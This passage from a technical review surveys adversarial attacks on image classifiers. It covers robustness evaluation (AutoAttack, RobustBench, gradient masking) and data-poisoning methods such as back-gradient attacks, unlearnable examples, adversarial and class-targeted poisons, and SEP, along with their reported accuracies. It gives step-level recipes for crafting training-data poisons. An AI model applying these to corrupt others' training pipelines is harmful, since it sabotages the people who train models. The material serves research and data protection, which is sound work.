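The fourth test would have exposed all four weak defences in the table. Square Attack did better than APGD with cross-entropy loss on each of them, but more than seven points worse on the two adversarially trained networks. The PGD-trained MNIST network narrowly fails the test, keeping 88.6% accuracy under Square Attack and 90.6% under APGD. Its first layer sets faint pixels to zero, which probably removes some useful gradients.

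*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applied the grey-image test to a range of networks. The outliers were two networks trained on one-step adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 16/255, and one network with clipped gradients. Adversarial interpolation also showed signs of gradient masking. AutoAttack had already reduced its reported robust accuracy from 68.7% to 36.5%.

Passing all the tests doesn't establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues say some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy the whole checklist. They consider it more important to design an attack for the specific defence, assuming the attacker knows how it works. They also advise against padding an evaluation with near-duplicate attacks, such as the basic iterative method and PGD.

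*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) followed this advice against thirteen published defences. In most cases this meant constructing a better loss, choosing how to optimise it, and repeating the process using what each attempt had revealed. This takes a lot of time and skill, and Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could overestimate robustness. They therefore proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

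### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every network it lists, welcomes stronger attacks from outsiders, and ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best figure is 73.71%, from a network with 93.68% clean accuracy that was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%, and an ordinary network has zero. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best figure is 42.66%.

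Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the newest of the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench dates from 2024. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, almost six points more than the most robust network.

The second-ranked entry on the CIFAR-10 list shows why AutoAttack alone is not enough. MeanSparse takes a trained robust network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Applied to the leading network, it raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been a new record. When APGD used BPDA to get past the added operation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse likewise raised the score from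 42.67% to 44.78%, and the adapted attack lowered it to 42.25%.

Bunzel ranks methods by AutoAttack score and so names MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10. The study's best ImageNet figure, 62.12% at 4/255, also comes from a MeanSparse network, so it may be too high by a point or more.

Some corrections are larger. A network built on differential equations had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when RobustBench added adversarial examples transferred from the network that this one was based on. Running Square Attack with more restarts lowered the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

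### How recent papers use these attacks

Papers from 2025 and 2026 usually treat AutoAttack as the main test, so cross-entropy stays in use through the suite's first component. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls the suite the current standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which studies whether networks leak their training data, uses it to measure how vulnerable they are to attack, running it at several budgets on 1,024 images per network.

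To save compute, some researchers still run only part of the suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses only Square Attack and the two versions of APGD, on a quarter of the test images. Its accuracy figures are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. That difference is small compared with the 30-point errors of earlier evaluations, but large enough to change the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

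FGSM and plain PGD now appear mostly as extra columns in results tables. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports accuracy under FGSM, 10-step PGD and 40-step PGD alongside APGD. Including the weak attacks is sensible, because a large gap between one-step and many-step accuracy would be a reason to suspect gradient masking. The paper also introduces BETA, which maximises the logit margin of each wrong class separately. With 30 steps, BETA nearly matches AutoAttack on the leading RobustBench networks, which is further evidence that the choice of loss matters more than the number of steps.

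Researchers have also adapted PGD to other limits on how an attacker may change an input. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attackers who may change only a few pixels, such as 20 in a CIFAR-10 image, but by any amount. Its baselines include a version of PGD for this limit, random search, and sAA, which combines several attacks. The new attack, GRS, was significantly stronger than sAA in eight settings and level with it in nine. GRS combines gradients with direct checks of the loss, so it can reject a change that the gradient wrongly predicts will help.

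## 2012 to 2020: poisoning as raising the loss of a future model

Research on poisoning began in computer security, separately from the work that led to FGSM and PGD. The poisoner also wants to raise a loss, but it is the loss of a model that has yet to be trained on the poisoned data, so the gradient is much harder to compute.

### The two-level problem

Suppose the attacker can add a small change δᵢ to each training image xᵢ. The problem is then

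max over allowed δ of the average over clean (x, y) of loss(θ\*, x, y)

where θ\* is the set of weights that minimises Σᵢ loss(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The second line is ordinary training on the poisoned images, and the first is the resulting model's loss on clean ones. The changes δ appear only in the second line, so they can affect the clean loss only through the weights. If an attacker adds new examples instead of altering old ones, the second line gains extra terms and the rest stays the same.

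To improve δ by following a gradient, the attacker has to know how the final weights would shift if one training pixel changed. This is easy to work out for a very simple model, such as one that only learns the average of its training values. If 99 clean values average 0, adding one poisoned value v moves the average to v/100, so the slope with respect to v is 1/100.

A deep network has no such formula. Training for fifty passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes about 19,500 weight updates, each of which depends on the one before. Computing the exact gradient requires differentiating back through all of them, whereas FGSM needs a single backward pass through a fixed network. The attacker would also have to retrain the network after each step on the poisons.

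### Exact gradients for support vector machines

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) avoided this by attacking a model whose training problem has a known solution. At an exact minimum, the slopes of the training loss satisfy fixed conditions. These conditions must still hold after a poisoned point moves slightly, so they determine how the solution shifts.

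For a smooth loss, let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Let M record how the poisoned point's weight gradient changes with its pixels. The weights shift by −H⁻¹M per unit of change in the point, so the chain rule gives

gradient of the clean loss with respect to the point = −∇L · H⁻¹ · M

where ∇L is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the weights. In the averaging example with squared error, H is 100 and M is −1, which gives the slope of 1/100 again.

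Biggio and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 images of two handwritten digits. The attack copied one image, gave it the wrong label and changed its pixels in small steps, recomputing the classifier after each one. It aimed to raise the hinge loss on 500 held-out images. This loss is zero when an answer is right by a sufficient margin, and otherwise rises linearly with the shortfall. In the runs they illustrated, adding a single image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. When the image was a 7 labelled "1", its lower stroke gradually straightened, making it look more like a 1.

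The attacker here chose the label and knew the whole training set. Results varied widely between runs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that attackers can poison classifiers that retrain on data gathered during use.

### Influence functions and a sign step on training images

The formula also works with cross-entropy, provided H is manageable. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derived it using the influence function, an older statistical tool that estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The attack needs only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector, so they approximated that product instead of computing H⁻¹ in full.

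They then repeated a step much like the basic iterative method, applied to a training image:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(gradient of the test loss with respect to x))

In "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" (2017), Koh and Liang computed how changing a training image's pixels would affect the test loss once the model was retrained. They adjusted the pixels to raise that loss, retraining the model after every step. The model classified images as dogs or fish and had 1,800 training images. They froze every layer of Inception v3 except the last, so retraining meant fitting a logistic regression to fixed features. For each of 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, they tried to flip the prediction by altering training images. Altering one training image was enough for 57% of the test images, altering two for 77%, and altering ten for all but one.

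Ten images are about 0.6% of the training set, but each attack used its own poison to target a single test image, so these figures don't measure damage to overall accuracy. In a separate test, one altered training image flipped the model's answers on 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog. As in the panda example, the changes were so small that saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them.

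### Reversing the training run

The formula assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, which rarely happens with deep networks. It also needs H, which has about 200 billion entries for a network with 450,000 weights. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) replaced full training with a short run of 60 to 200 steps and differentiated through those steps. Storing the weights from every step takes a lot of memory, so they reconstructed the weights in reverse order. Each training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, and adding it back approximately recovers the previous weights.

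For classifiers with several classes, the attack maximised cross-entropy on clean held-out data. An attacker who controlled 15% of a spam filter's training data could raise the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden units to 25%. On MNIST, with 1,000 training digits, poison making up less than 6% of the data nearly doubled the error of softmax regression.

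A convolutional network was much more resistant. Ten poisoned points among 1,000 images did not significantly raise its error, although the same number raised softmax regression's error from 2% to 4.3%. Poisoned points generated using softmax regression had no effect on the convolutional network. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls the attack ineffective on neural networks because it reduced their accuracy by less than 1%.

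### From a few points to every image

In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) changed the threat model by letting the attacker alter every training image, but only slightly and without changing the labels. They argued that this is realistic when the "attacker" owns the data. For example, an organisation might release a dataset for peer review or academic research but not want the recipients to build a working model from it.

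Their method, DeepConfuse, trains a second network, the generator, to take an image and output a perturbation within the budget. In each of 500 rounds, the researchers trained a fresh classifier on the perturbed images and recorded its weights along the way. From each set of recorded weights, they took one trial training step on perturbed images, measured the cross-entropy loss on clean images, and adjusted the generator to raise that loss. They therefore had to backpropagate through only one training step at a time instead of thousands.

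| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after training on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 (about 8/255) | 77.28% | 28.77% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% |

Guessing would get 10% of the MNIST digits right, so a network that scores 0.25% has learned something systematically wrong. But the MNIST budget is large, and accuracy fell sharply only once the budget exceeded 0.15. The ImageNet result is close to guessing between two classes, but the test set had only 100 pictures and the runs varied by about 11 points.

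### Gradient alignment

Looking a few training steps ahead still takes a lot of computation. MetaPoison, a 2020 attack that targets single test images, unrolled two training steps on each of 24 models. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that it took as much computation as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training.

They proposed matching directions instead. If the gradient of the training loss points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's own loss, every training step also lowers the attacker's loss. So they took one normally trained network, held its weights fixed, and altered the images to minimise

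1 − cos(∇θ of the attacker's loss, ∇θ of the training loss on the poisoned images)

Both gradients are with respect to the weights, unlike those in GradAlign, which are with respect to the input. The gradients are only certain to match at the weights used to craft the poison, and the attack relies on them still matching at the other weights a new network passes through during training.

Geiping and colleagues also targeted single test images. Changing pixel values by up to 8/255 in 0.05% of ImageNet's training images made a newly trained network give the intended wrong answer 80% of the time, and crafting the poison took under four GPU hours. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, random cropping and flipping during training cut the attack's success from 100% to 32.5%, but applying the same transformations while crafting the poisons restored it to 91.25%.

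In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) turned alignment into an availability attack. The stated purpose was again protection, this time for social media companies that publish users' photographs but don't want competitors to train on them. The attacker lowers p, the probability of the correct label, by minimising a "reverse" cross-entropy loss, −ln(1 − p).

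Negating ordinary cross-entropy would also drive p down, but the two losses weight the images differently. When the model classifies an image correctly with 99% confidence, the slope with respect to the correct logit has a size of 0.01 for ordinary cross-entropy and 0.99 for the reverse version. The images the model is most confident about therefore contribute strongly to the reverse version.

Altering every CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 cut accuracy from 93.16% to 36.83% when the new network had the same architecture and training procedure as the model used to craft the changes. Under an independent training procedure, accuracy was between 48% and 56% across five architectures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.70% to 37.58%. Random noise of the same size left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 90.52%, so the damage came from the calculated pattern.

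*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) replaced the two-level problem with an ordinary adversarial attack. It also compared the earlier methods on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Networks reached 31.10% accuracy after training on DeepConfuse images and 53.67% after training on aligned ones. DeepConfuse, the older method, did more damage, but its generator took five to seven GPU days to train even on simple datasets.

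### Controlling only a few per cent of the data

A company can alter every image it publishes, but an outsider who plants pictures on the web for others to collect usually controls only a small share of a training set. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested the outsider's case on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets by adding poisoned samples equal to 3% of the training data.

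Their own attack, TGDA, approximates the −∇L · H⁻¹ · M formula and uses a generator to make all the poisons at once, with correct labels. The last three columns give the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Wrong labels | Back-gradient | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
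| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | – | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | – | 5.54 |

The back-gradient attack ran for 2,153 hours against the MNIST convolutional network and was too slow to try on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues also found that both this attack and the 2012 attack weakened as the training set grew, even with the share of poison fixed at 3%. The dramatic early results were therefore partly due to small training sets of 100 or 1,000 examples. Still, a 5.54-point drop in accuracy more than doubles ResNet-18's error rate, which would matter in many applications.

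One baseline, the min-max attack, picks poisons that maximise the loss on the training data, poisons included, and ignores clean held-out data. It failed against the MNIST convolutional network, whose accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%. Training on examples that are hard to fit therefore does not necessarily harm a model.

Small-share attacks could be weak because researchers had not optimised them well enough, or because there is a real barrier. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found evidence of a barrier. They first changed the weights of the MNIST convolutional network directly. A 50% relative change cut accuracy to 73%, whereas the 3% poison had changed the weights by 74% and left accuracy at 98%. Weights with much lower accuracy therefore existed within that distance, but training on the poisoned data had not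 reached them.

They then calculated how much poison it takes to reach a chosen set of weights w. Training can settle at w only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel there. For logistic regression, one example's gradient has a component along w equal to −t/(1 + eᵗ), where t is the logit in favour of the example's label. No image can push this below about −0.28, because the slope of cross-entropy shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the clean examples average +0.028 in this direction, there must be at least one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. Squared error has no such limit. In the averaging example, a single value of 10,000 moves the average from 0 to 100.

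Lu and colleagues used this analysis to build a stronger attack than earlier ones, though they still describe attacks that poison a small share of a modern network's training data as underwhelming. Their threshold applies to one chosen set of weights at a time, so it does not rule out other harmful weights that less poison could reach.

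## 2021: adversarial examples used as training data

DeepConfuse and gradient alignment were attempts to approximate the two-level problem of raising a future model's loss. In 2021, two groups did more damage with methods that don't calculate that loss. Both used PGD to change every training image slightly and kept the correct labels. One group changed the images to lower cross-entropy and the other to raise it, but networks trained on either version did badly on unmodified images.

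### Lowering the loss: unlearnable examples

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a method meant to let people post photographs online without helping anyone train a model on them. The slope of cross-entropy shrinks as a network becomes more confident in the correct label, so an image it already classifies confidently barely changes the weights. The method uses this by adding a perturbation that makes an image easy to classify early in training, so that the network learns little else from it.

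The objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ min over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

It differs from the formula for adversarial training only in the inner step, which is a minimum instead of a maximum. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the crafting model and a budget of 8/255:

1. Train the crafting model on ten batches of perturbed images.
2. Hold the model fixed and update the perturbation on every training image with 20 PGD steps of size ε/10, each lowering the loss on the correct label.
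3. Repeat both steps until the model misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images.

The training in the first step has to be short, because with longer training the crafting model would learn to recognise the pictures themselves, leaving little loss for the perturbations to remove. The whole procedure takes about 60% as long as an ordinary training run.

A class-wise version adds one shared pattern to every image of a class. It takes only about 10% as long as ordinary training, because a fifth of the images is enough to compute the patterns. These are the accuracies of a new ResNet-18 on clean test images (SVHN contains photographs of house numbers):

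| Training set | Clean images | A perturbation for each image | One pattern for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.0% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 19.9% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 14.8% | 4.0% |

The perturbations also worked on other architectures, although an older network, VGG-11, still reached 29.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a doubled budget of 16/255, separate perturbations cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 60.4% to 12.2%. Shared patterns reduced accuracy more in most of these tests, but Huang and colleagues warn that they are easier to discover.

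### Raising the loss: adversarial poisons

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl and colleagues took the opposite approach. They trained a crafting model on clean images, fixed its weights θ₀, and solved

max over allowed δ of Σᵢ loss(θ₀, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The weights do not depend on δ, so this is an ordinary evasion attack on training images.

For CIFAR-10, the crafting model was a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs. The researchers ran 250 PGD steps on each image, with random data augmentation before each gradient, and saved the result under its original label. They then trained new networks from scratch on these adversarial poisons, without using any knowledge of those networks to craft them. With every perturbation limited to 8/255, a new ResNet-18 reached the following accuracies on clean test images:

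| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog, which tries to make training gradients vanish | 84.24% |
| Unlearnable examples | 19.85% |
| Adversarial poisons | 6.25% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the poisoned network did worse than chance. Four other architectures ended with accuracies between 6.1% and 11.0%. The result depends on the perturbation budget, and at 4/255 the ResNet-18 reached 40.1%.

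Each adversarial poison depends only on its own image and the fixed crafting model, so a social media company could process photographs as users upload them. Fowl and colleagues say that the loss-lowering method needs the whole training set at once. That is true of the main CIFAR-10 procedure, but Huang and colleagues also made perturbations using a separate, smaller dataset. The loss-raising method needs enough clean data to train a good crafting model. Training that model and crafting the CIFAR-10 poisons took roughly six hours on four GPUs, or about an eighth of that with a ready-made model and a single restart.

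### Why the wrong class matters

Fowl and colleagues also tried a class-targeted version, which lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label:

min over allowed δ of Σᵢ loss(θ₀, xᵢ + δᵢ, g(yᵢ))

The function g assigns each class a wrong class that no other class shares. On CIFAR-10 it moved each label three places down the list. PGD therefore changed every cat picture towards "frog" and every frog picture towards "truck", while the labels remained "cat" and "frog".

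On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the two versions were about equally harmful. On ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 trained on clean images reached 66.56%, the difference was very large:

| Poison | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 40.14% | 6.25% | 45.07% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted | 23.79% | 7.25% | 3.57% | 1.45% |

Untargeted poisoning therefore did about as much damage on ImageNet as gradient alignment had done in a shorter training run.

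Fowl and colleagues suggest that plain maximisation is weak because it doesn't control which wrong class an image moves towards. They found that untargeted attacks can push images into a relatively small number of classes. Suppose the crafting model classifies the altered images from 1,000 classes into only 50. Features of each of those 50 classes then appear under about 20 different labels. A network that relied on these features alone would pick the right label only about one time in 20, so training favours the real content of the pictures instead. In the class-targeted version, frog features appear only under "cat", so they predict the label reliably during training but mislead the network afterwards.

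The same problem makes untargeted poisons unreliable on small datasets. PGD's random starting point affects which wrong class an image moves towards, and some poisoned versions of a dataset do much less damage than others. Fowl and colleagues report untargeted figures from one of their better versions, so the 6.25% is closer to a good outcome for the attacker than to a typical one. The class-targeted 7.25% is more dependable.

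Later tests support the explanation, showing that the gap between untargeted and class-targeted poisons already appears on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, found that a network reached 42.7% accuracy after training on untargeted poisons and 3.2% after training on class-targeted ones.

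### Protecting faces

Both groups tested their methods on face recognition. Huang and colleagues perturbed the training photographs of 50 people in the WebFace dataset and left those of 10,525 others unchanged. A network trained on all these photographs recognised the 50 people in unaltered photographs only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. Fowl and colleagues repeated the test with class-targeted poisons and lowered the 16% to 8%.

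The comparison somewhat favours the loss-raising method, because Fowl and colleagues made their poisons on a model already trained on WebFace, while Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and photographs of 100 people from another dataset.

A person with a low recognition rate may still be identifiable. Many face systems check whether two photographs show the same person, rather than choosing from a list of known people. Huang and colleagues found that their network could still do this fairly well for the 50 protected people, because it had learned general facial features from everyone else. This ability nearly disappeared only when they perturbed the entire dataset, which reduced the area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) from 0.9975 to 0.5321.

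### Twenty steps or 250?

Huang and colleagues had also tried raising the loss, but concluded that it didn't work. They ran 20 PGD steps on each CIFAR-10 training image, using a trained ResNet-18, and found that a new network learned almost normally from the perturbed images. They reasoned that high-loss images contribute more to learning than low-loss ones. Fowl and colleagues reported the opposite a few months later, using the same dataset, crafting architecture and perturbation budget.

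Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, present the number of steps as the difference, with 20 steps too few and 250 enough. Fowl and colleagues' own comparisons partly support this. All of these poisons have a budget of 8/255, and the figures are accuracies on clean test images:

| How the poisons were made | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
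| PGD, 50 steps | 16.5% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.9% | 16.1% | 11.7% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.3% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 48.4% | 59.8% | 19.3% |
| Adversarially trained crafting model | 81.8% | 85.6% | 81.0% |

More steps make stronger poisons, but 50 steps already damaged a ResNet-18 more than unlearnable examples did, and even FGSM lowered its accuracy by 18 percentage points. The comparison did not include 20 steps. If the trend is smooth, 20 steps should do substantial harm, so the step count alone probably does not explain why Huang and colleagues saw almost no harm.

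Neither data augmentation during crafting nor the choice of crafting architecture explains the conflict. Augmentation made little difference, since a variant of PGD left 6.2% accuracy with it and 7.0% without it. Architecture mattered more, but poisons from four other ordinary networks still held a ResNet-18 to between 9.7% and 18.5%. The instability of untargeted poisons is a better explanation. Huang and colleagues may have made a weak set, while Fowl and colleagues reported one of their stronger ones. The two groups also trained their new networks differently, and neither repeated the other's experiment with only the number of steps changed, so the conflict remains partly unexplained.

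Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 250 presumably helps by strengthening the features of the wrong class, because the extra steps can keep raising the loss on images that the crafting model already misclassifies. They can hardly make many more images adversarial, since 20 steps are usually enough to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image.

The result for the Carlini-Wagner loss fits this account. This loss is often better than cross-entropy for testing a defence, but here it made a much weaker poison. In Carlini and Wagner's original attack, the loss stops improving once the wrong logit leads by a set margin. That is sensible for evasion, where any wrong answer counts as a success, but it would be a disadvantage in poisoning if a new network learns mainly from strong wrong features.

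Huang and colleagues' experiments with shared patterns also suggest that consistency matters. They computed one loss-raising pattern for each class and added it to all of that class's images. A new network trained on these images never exceeded 50% accuracy during training. A random pattern for each class also worked, but only after about 15 epochs, so an engineer could avoid most of the damage by stopping early. A pattern that always accompanies the same label can therefore mislead a network whether it raises the loss, lowers it or is random. Class-targeted poisons have some of this consistency because they move every image of a class towards the same wrong class.

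The last row of the table shows that poisons crafted on an adversarially trained network were almost useless, so a high loss on some model is not enough to make a poison effective. Fowl and colleagues explain that such a network relies on different features from an ordinary one, so a new network would not readily learn the features that fool the adversarially trained one.

### More crafting models instead of more steps

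Poisons crafted with a single model reflect only the features which that model associates with a class, such as frogs. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Self-Ensemble Protection* that poisons should disrupt a whole training run, during which a network passes through many states. They trained one crafting model and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Their attack, SEP, then took a class-targeted PGD step along the sum of the gradients from all the checkpoints.

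For a given image, the gradients of different checkpoints were nearly at right angles to one another. Although the checkpoints all came from one training run, their gradients varied about as much as those of networks with different architectures.

Chen and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10 with a budget of only 2/255, keeping the amount of computation for crafting roughly equal:

| Crafting models | Gradients per image | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Average over five architectures |
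|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model | 1,000 | 41.4% | 45.1% |
| 30 checkpoints from one run | 900 | 19.9% | 21.3% |
| 30 separately trained models | 900 | 16.3% | 19.9% |
| 15 checkpoints, with both refinements | 900 | 14.7% | 17.5% |

The checkpoint attack took only 30 steps per image, using 30 gradients for each step, and did far more damage than a 1,000-step attack on a single model. This is further evidence that there is nothing special about 250 steps. A short attack can make strong poisons if its steps go in better directions.

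The two refinements in the last row take the method away from cross-entropy. One moves the image's features, just before the final layer, towards the average features of the chosen wrong class. The other is a correction that steadies the combined gradient. But most of the improvement over the single model comes from the checkpoints, and Chen and colleagues found little benefit in using more than about 30 of them.

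At the usual budget of 8/255 there was less room to improve, and the full method lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.25% to 4.73%. Small budgets did not work on every architecture. On CIFAR-100 at 2/255, most architectures ended with between 19% and 28% accuracy, but a VGG16 network still reached 66.7%.

### Poisons for training without labels

Someone who collects poisoned pictures could use them for contrastive learning instead of training an ordinary classifier. In contrastive learning, a network first trains without labels. The training procedure makes two randomly altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey. It then adjusts the network to give those two copies similar features and different pictures dissimilar ones. Afterwards, a linear classifier learns the classes from these features.

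Contrastive learning bypasses most poisons that rely on a link between perturbation and label. Wang and colleagues tested SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. It reached 89.0% accuracy after training on unlearnable examples and 86.1% after training on DeepConfuse, compared with 91.3% on clean data. The loss-raising poisons lowered accuracy much further, to 48.4% in the class-targeted version and 41.5% in the untargeted one, even though Fowl and colleagues had not designed them to work against contrastive learning.

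Wang and colleagues then looked for a way to strengthen both families that took little compute. They had noticed that when a network trains with labels on images altered as heavily as in contrastive learning, its contrastive loss falls along with its cross-entropy. Such a network can therefore replace a contrastive one. Their augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) applies these alterations while training the crafting model and again before computing each PGD gradient. The same change to Huang and colleagues' method gives augmented unlearnable examples (AUE).

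The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, after SimCLR, and after whichever of ordinary training and four contrastive methods worked best for the data collector:

| Poison | Ordinary training | SimCLR | Best of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted | 9.5% | 48.4% | 53.8% |
| Untargeted | 9.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% |
| SEP, with refinements | 2.3% | 37.3% | 42.8% |
| AAP, class-targeted | 9.2% | 39.1% | 43.3% |
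| AAP, untargeted | 29.7% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| AUE | 18.9% | 52.4% | 58.2% |

If the collector uses the training method that works best against each attack, untargeted AAP leaves them with the lowest accuracy, but it is about 20 points less damaging to ordinary training. On this dataset, no attack reduces every training method to chance accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, the untargeted poisons that had worked poorly against ordinary training were very effective against contrastive learning. They reduced accuracy to between 9.8% and 14.0%, compared with 25.6% to 28.8% for class-targeted poisons. Contrastive training ignores labels, so it may matter less whether a wrong feature always appears under the same label.

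The advantage of raising the loss disappeared on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the highest accuracy a collector could reach was 24.8% with class-targeted AAP and 7.5% with AUE. Both attacks took two to three hours to poison a CIFAR dataset on one GPU, whereas rival methods that compute the contrastive loss directly took between 8.5 and 48 hours.

### How loss-raising poisons rank in 2026

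Two 2026 papers, *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* by Zhu, Miao and colleagues and another by Liu and colleagues, compare the methods on CIFAR-10. Each also introduces a new method that does not raise cross-entropy. Zhu and colleagues' MI-UE gives perturbed images of the same class very similar internal features. Liu and colleagues' PIL uses a linear classifier as its crafting model and adds patterns that let this classifier easily predict the label.

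| Poison | Accuracy, Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy, Liu and colleagues | Crafting time, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 91.5% | – |
| Unlearnable examples | 24.2% | 24.8% | 28 min |
| Adversarial poisons | 11.2% | 19.1% | 11 h |
| SEP | – | 8.9% | 7.4 h |
| Autoregressive noise (no crafting model) | 17.4% | 17.6% | 4.2 h |
| MI-UE | 10.0% | – | – |
| PIL | – | 12.9% | 41 s |

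Adversarial poisons came second of the nine methods that Zhu and colleagues tested, about a point behind MI-UE. Liu and colleagues ranked the class-targeted version fourth of nine, behind PIL, autoregressive noise and the top-ranked method, SEP, which extends the class-targeted attack. Using a fixed model to push images towards a wrong class is therefore still one of the methods that harm ordinary training most, but it is no longer clearly the best and is among the slowest.

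Small differences in these rankings mean little, because results for the same method vary between experiments. Class-targeted poisons at 8/255 left a ResNet-18 with 7.25% accuracy in the original experiments, 9.5% in Wang and colleagues' and 19.1% in Liu and colleagues'. The order also depends on how the new network trains. When Liu and colleagues left out the usual random cropping and flipping, accuracy was 35.9% with class-targeted poisons and 21.4% with unlearnable examples, reversing their order.

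Researchers disagree on the ideal score. Chen and colleagues treat 4.73% as better than 6.25%, whereas Liu and colleagues treat results closest to 10% as best. When a network scores well below random guessing, its wrong answers still carry information about the right ones.

Evidence from real use is limited. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that owners can use to protect their pictures. It lists no evidence of deployment for SEP, AAP, AUE or MI-UE. For the two original 2021 methods, it lists application scenarios, such as the face experiments, but no tests on systems outside the researchers' control.

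## Why models learn the wrong thing from perturbed data

Networks trained on images perturbed to raise the loss fail on clean images, and so do networks trained on images perturbed to lower it. One explanation is that the perturbations contain real features of other classes. Another is that they contain meaningless patterns that are easier to learn than the images themselves. Two accounts from 2026 concern how the network itself changes. These explanations make different predictions about what a poisoned network has learned.

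### Useful features that people cannot see

The idea that perturbations contain real features comes from research on evasion. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

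average over (x, y) of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a feature f measures some faint texture, y · f(x) averages 0.3 on clean images with labels y = ±1, and an attacker can shift f(x) by 0.5 in either direction. The attack can lower the average to −0.2, so the texture helps classify clean images but, on average, points to the wrong class on attacked ones. Ordinary training still uses the texture because it lowers the loss on clean images.

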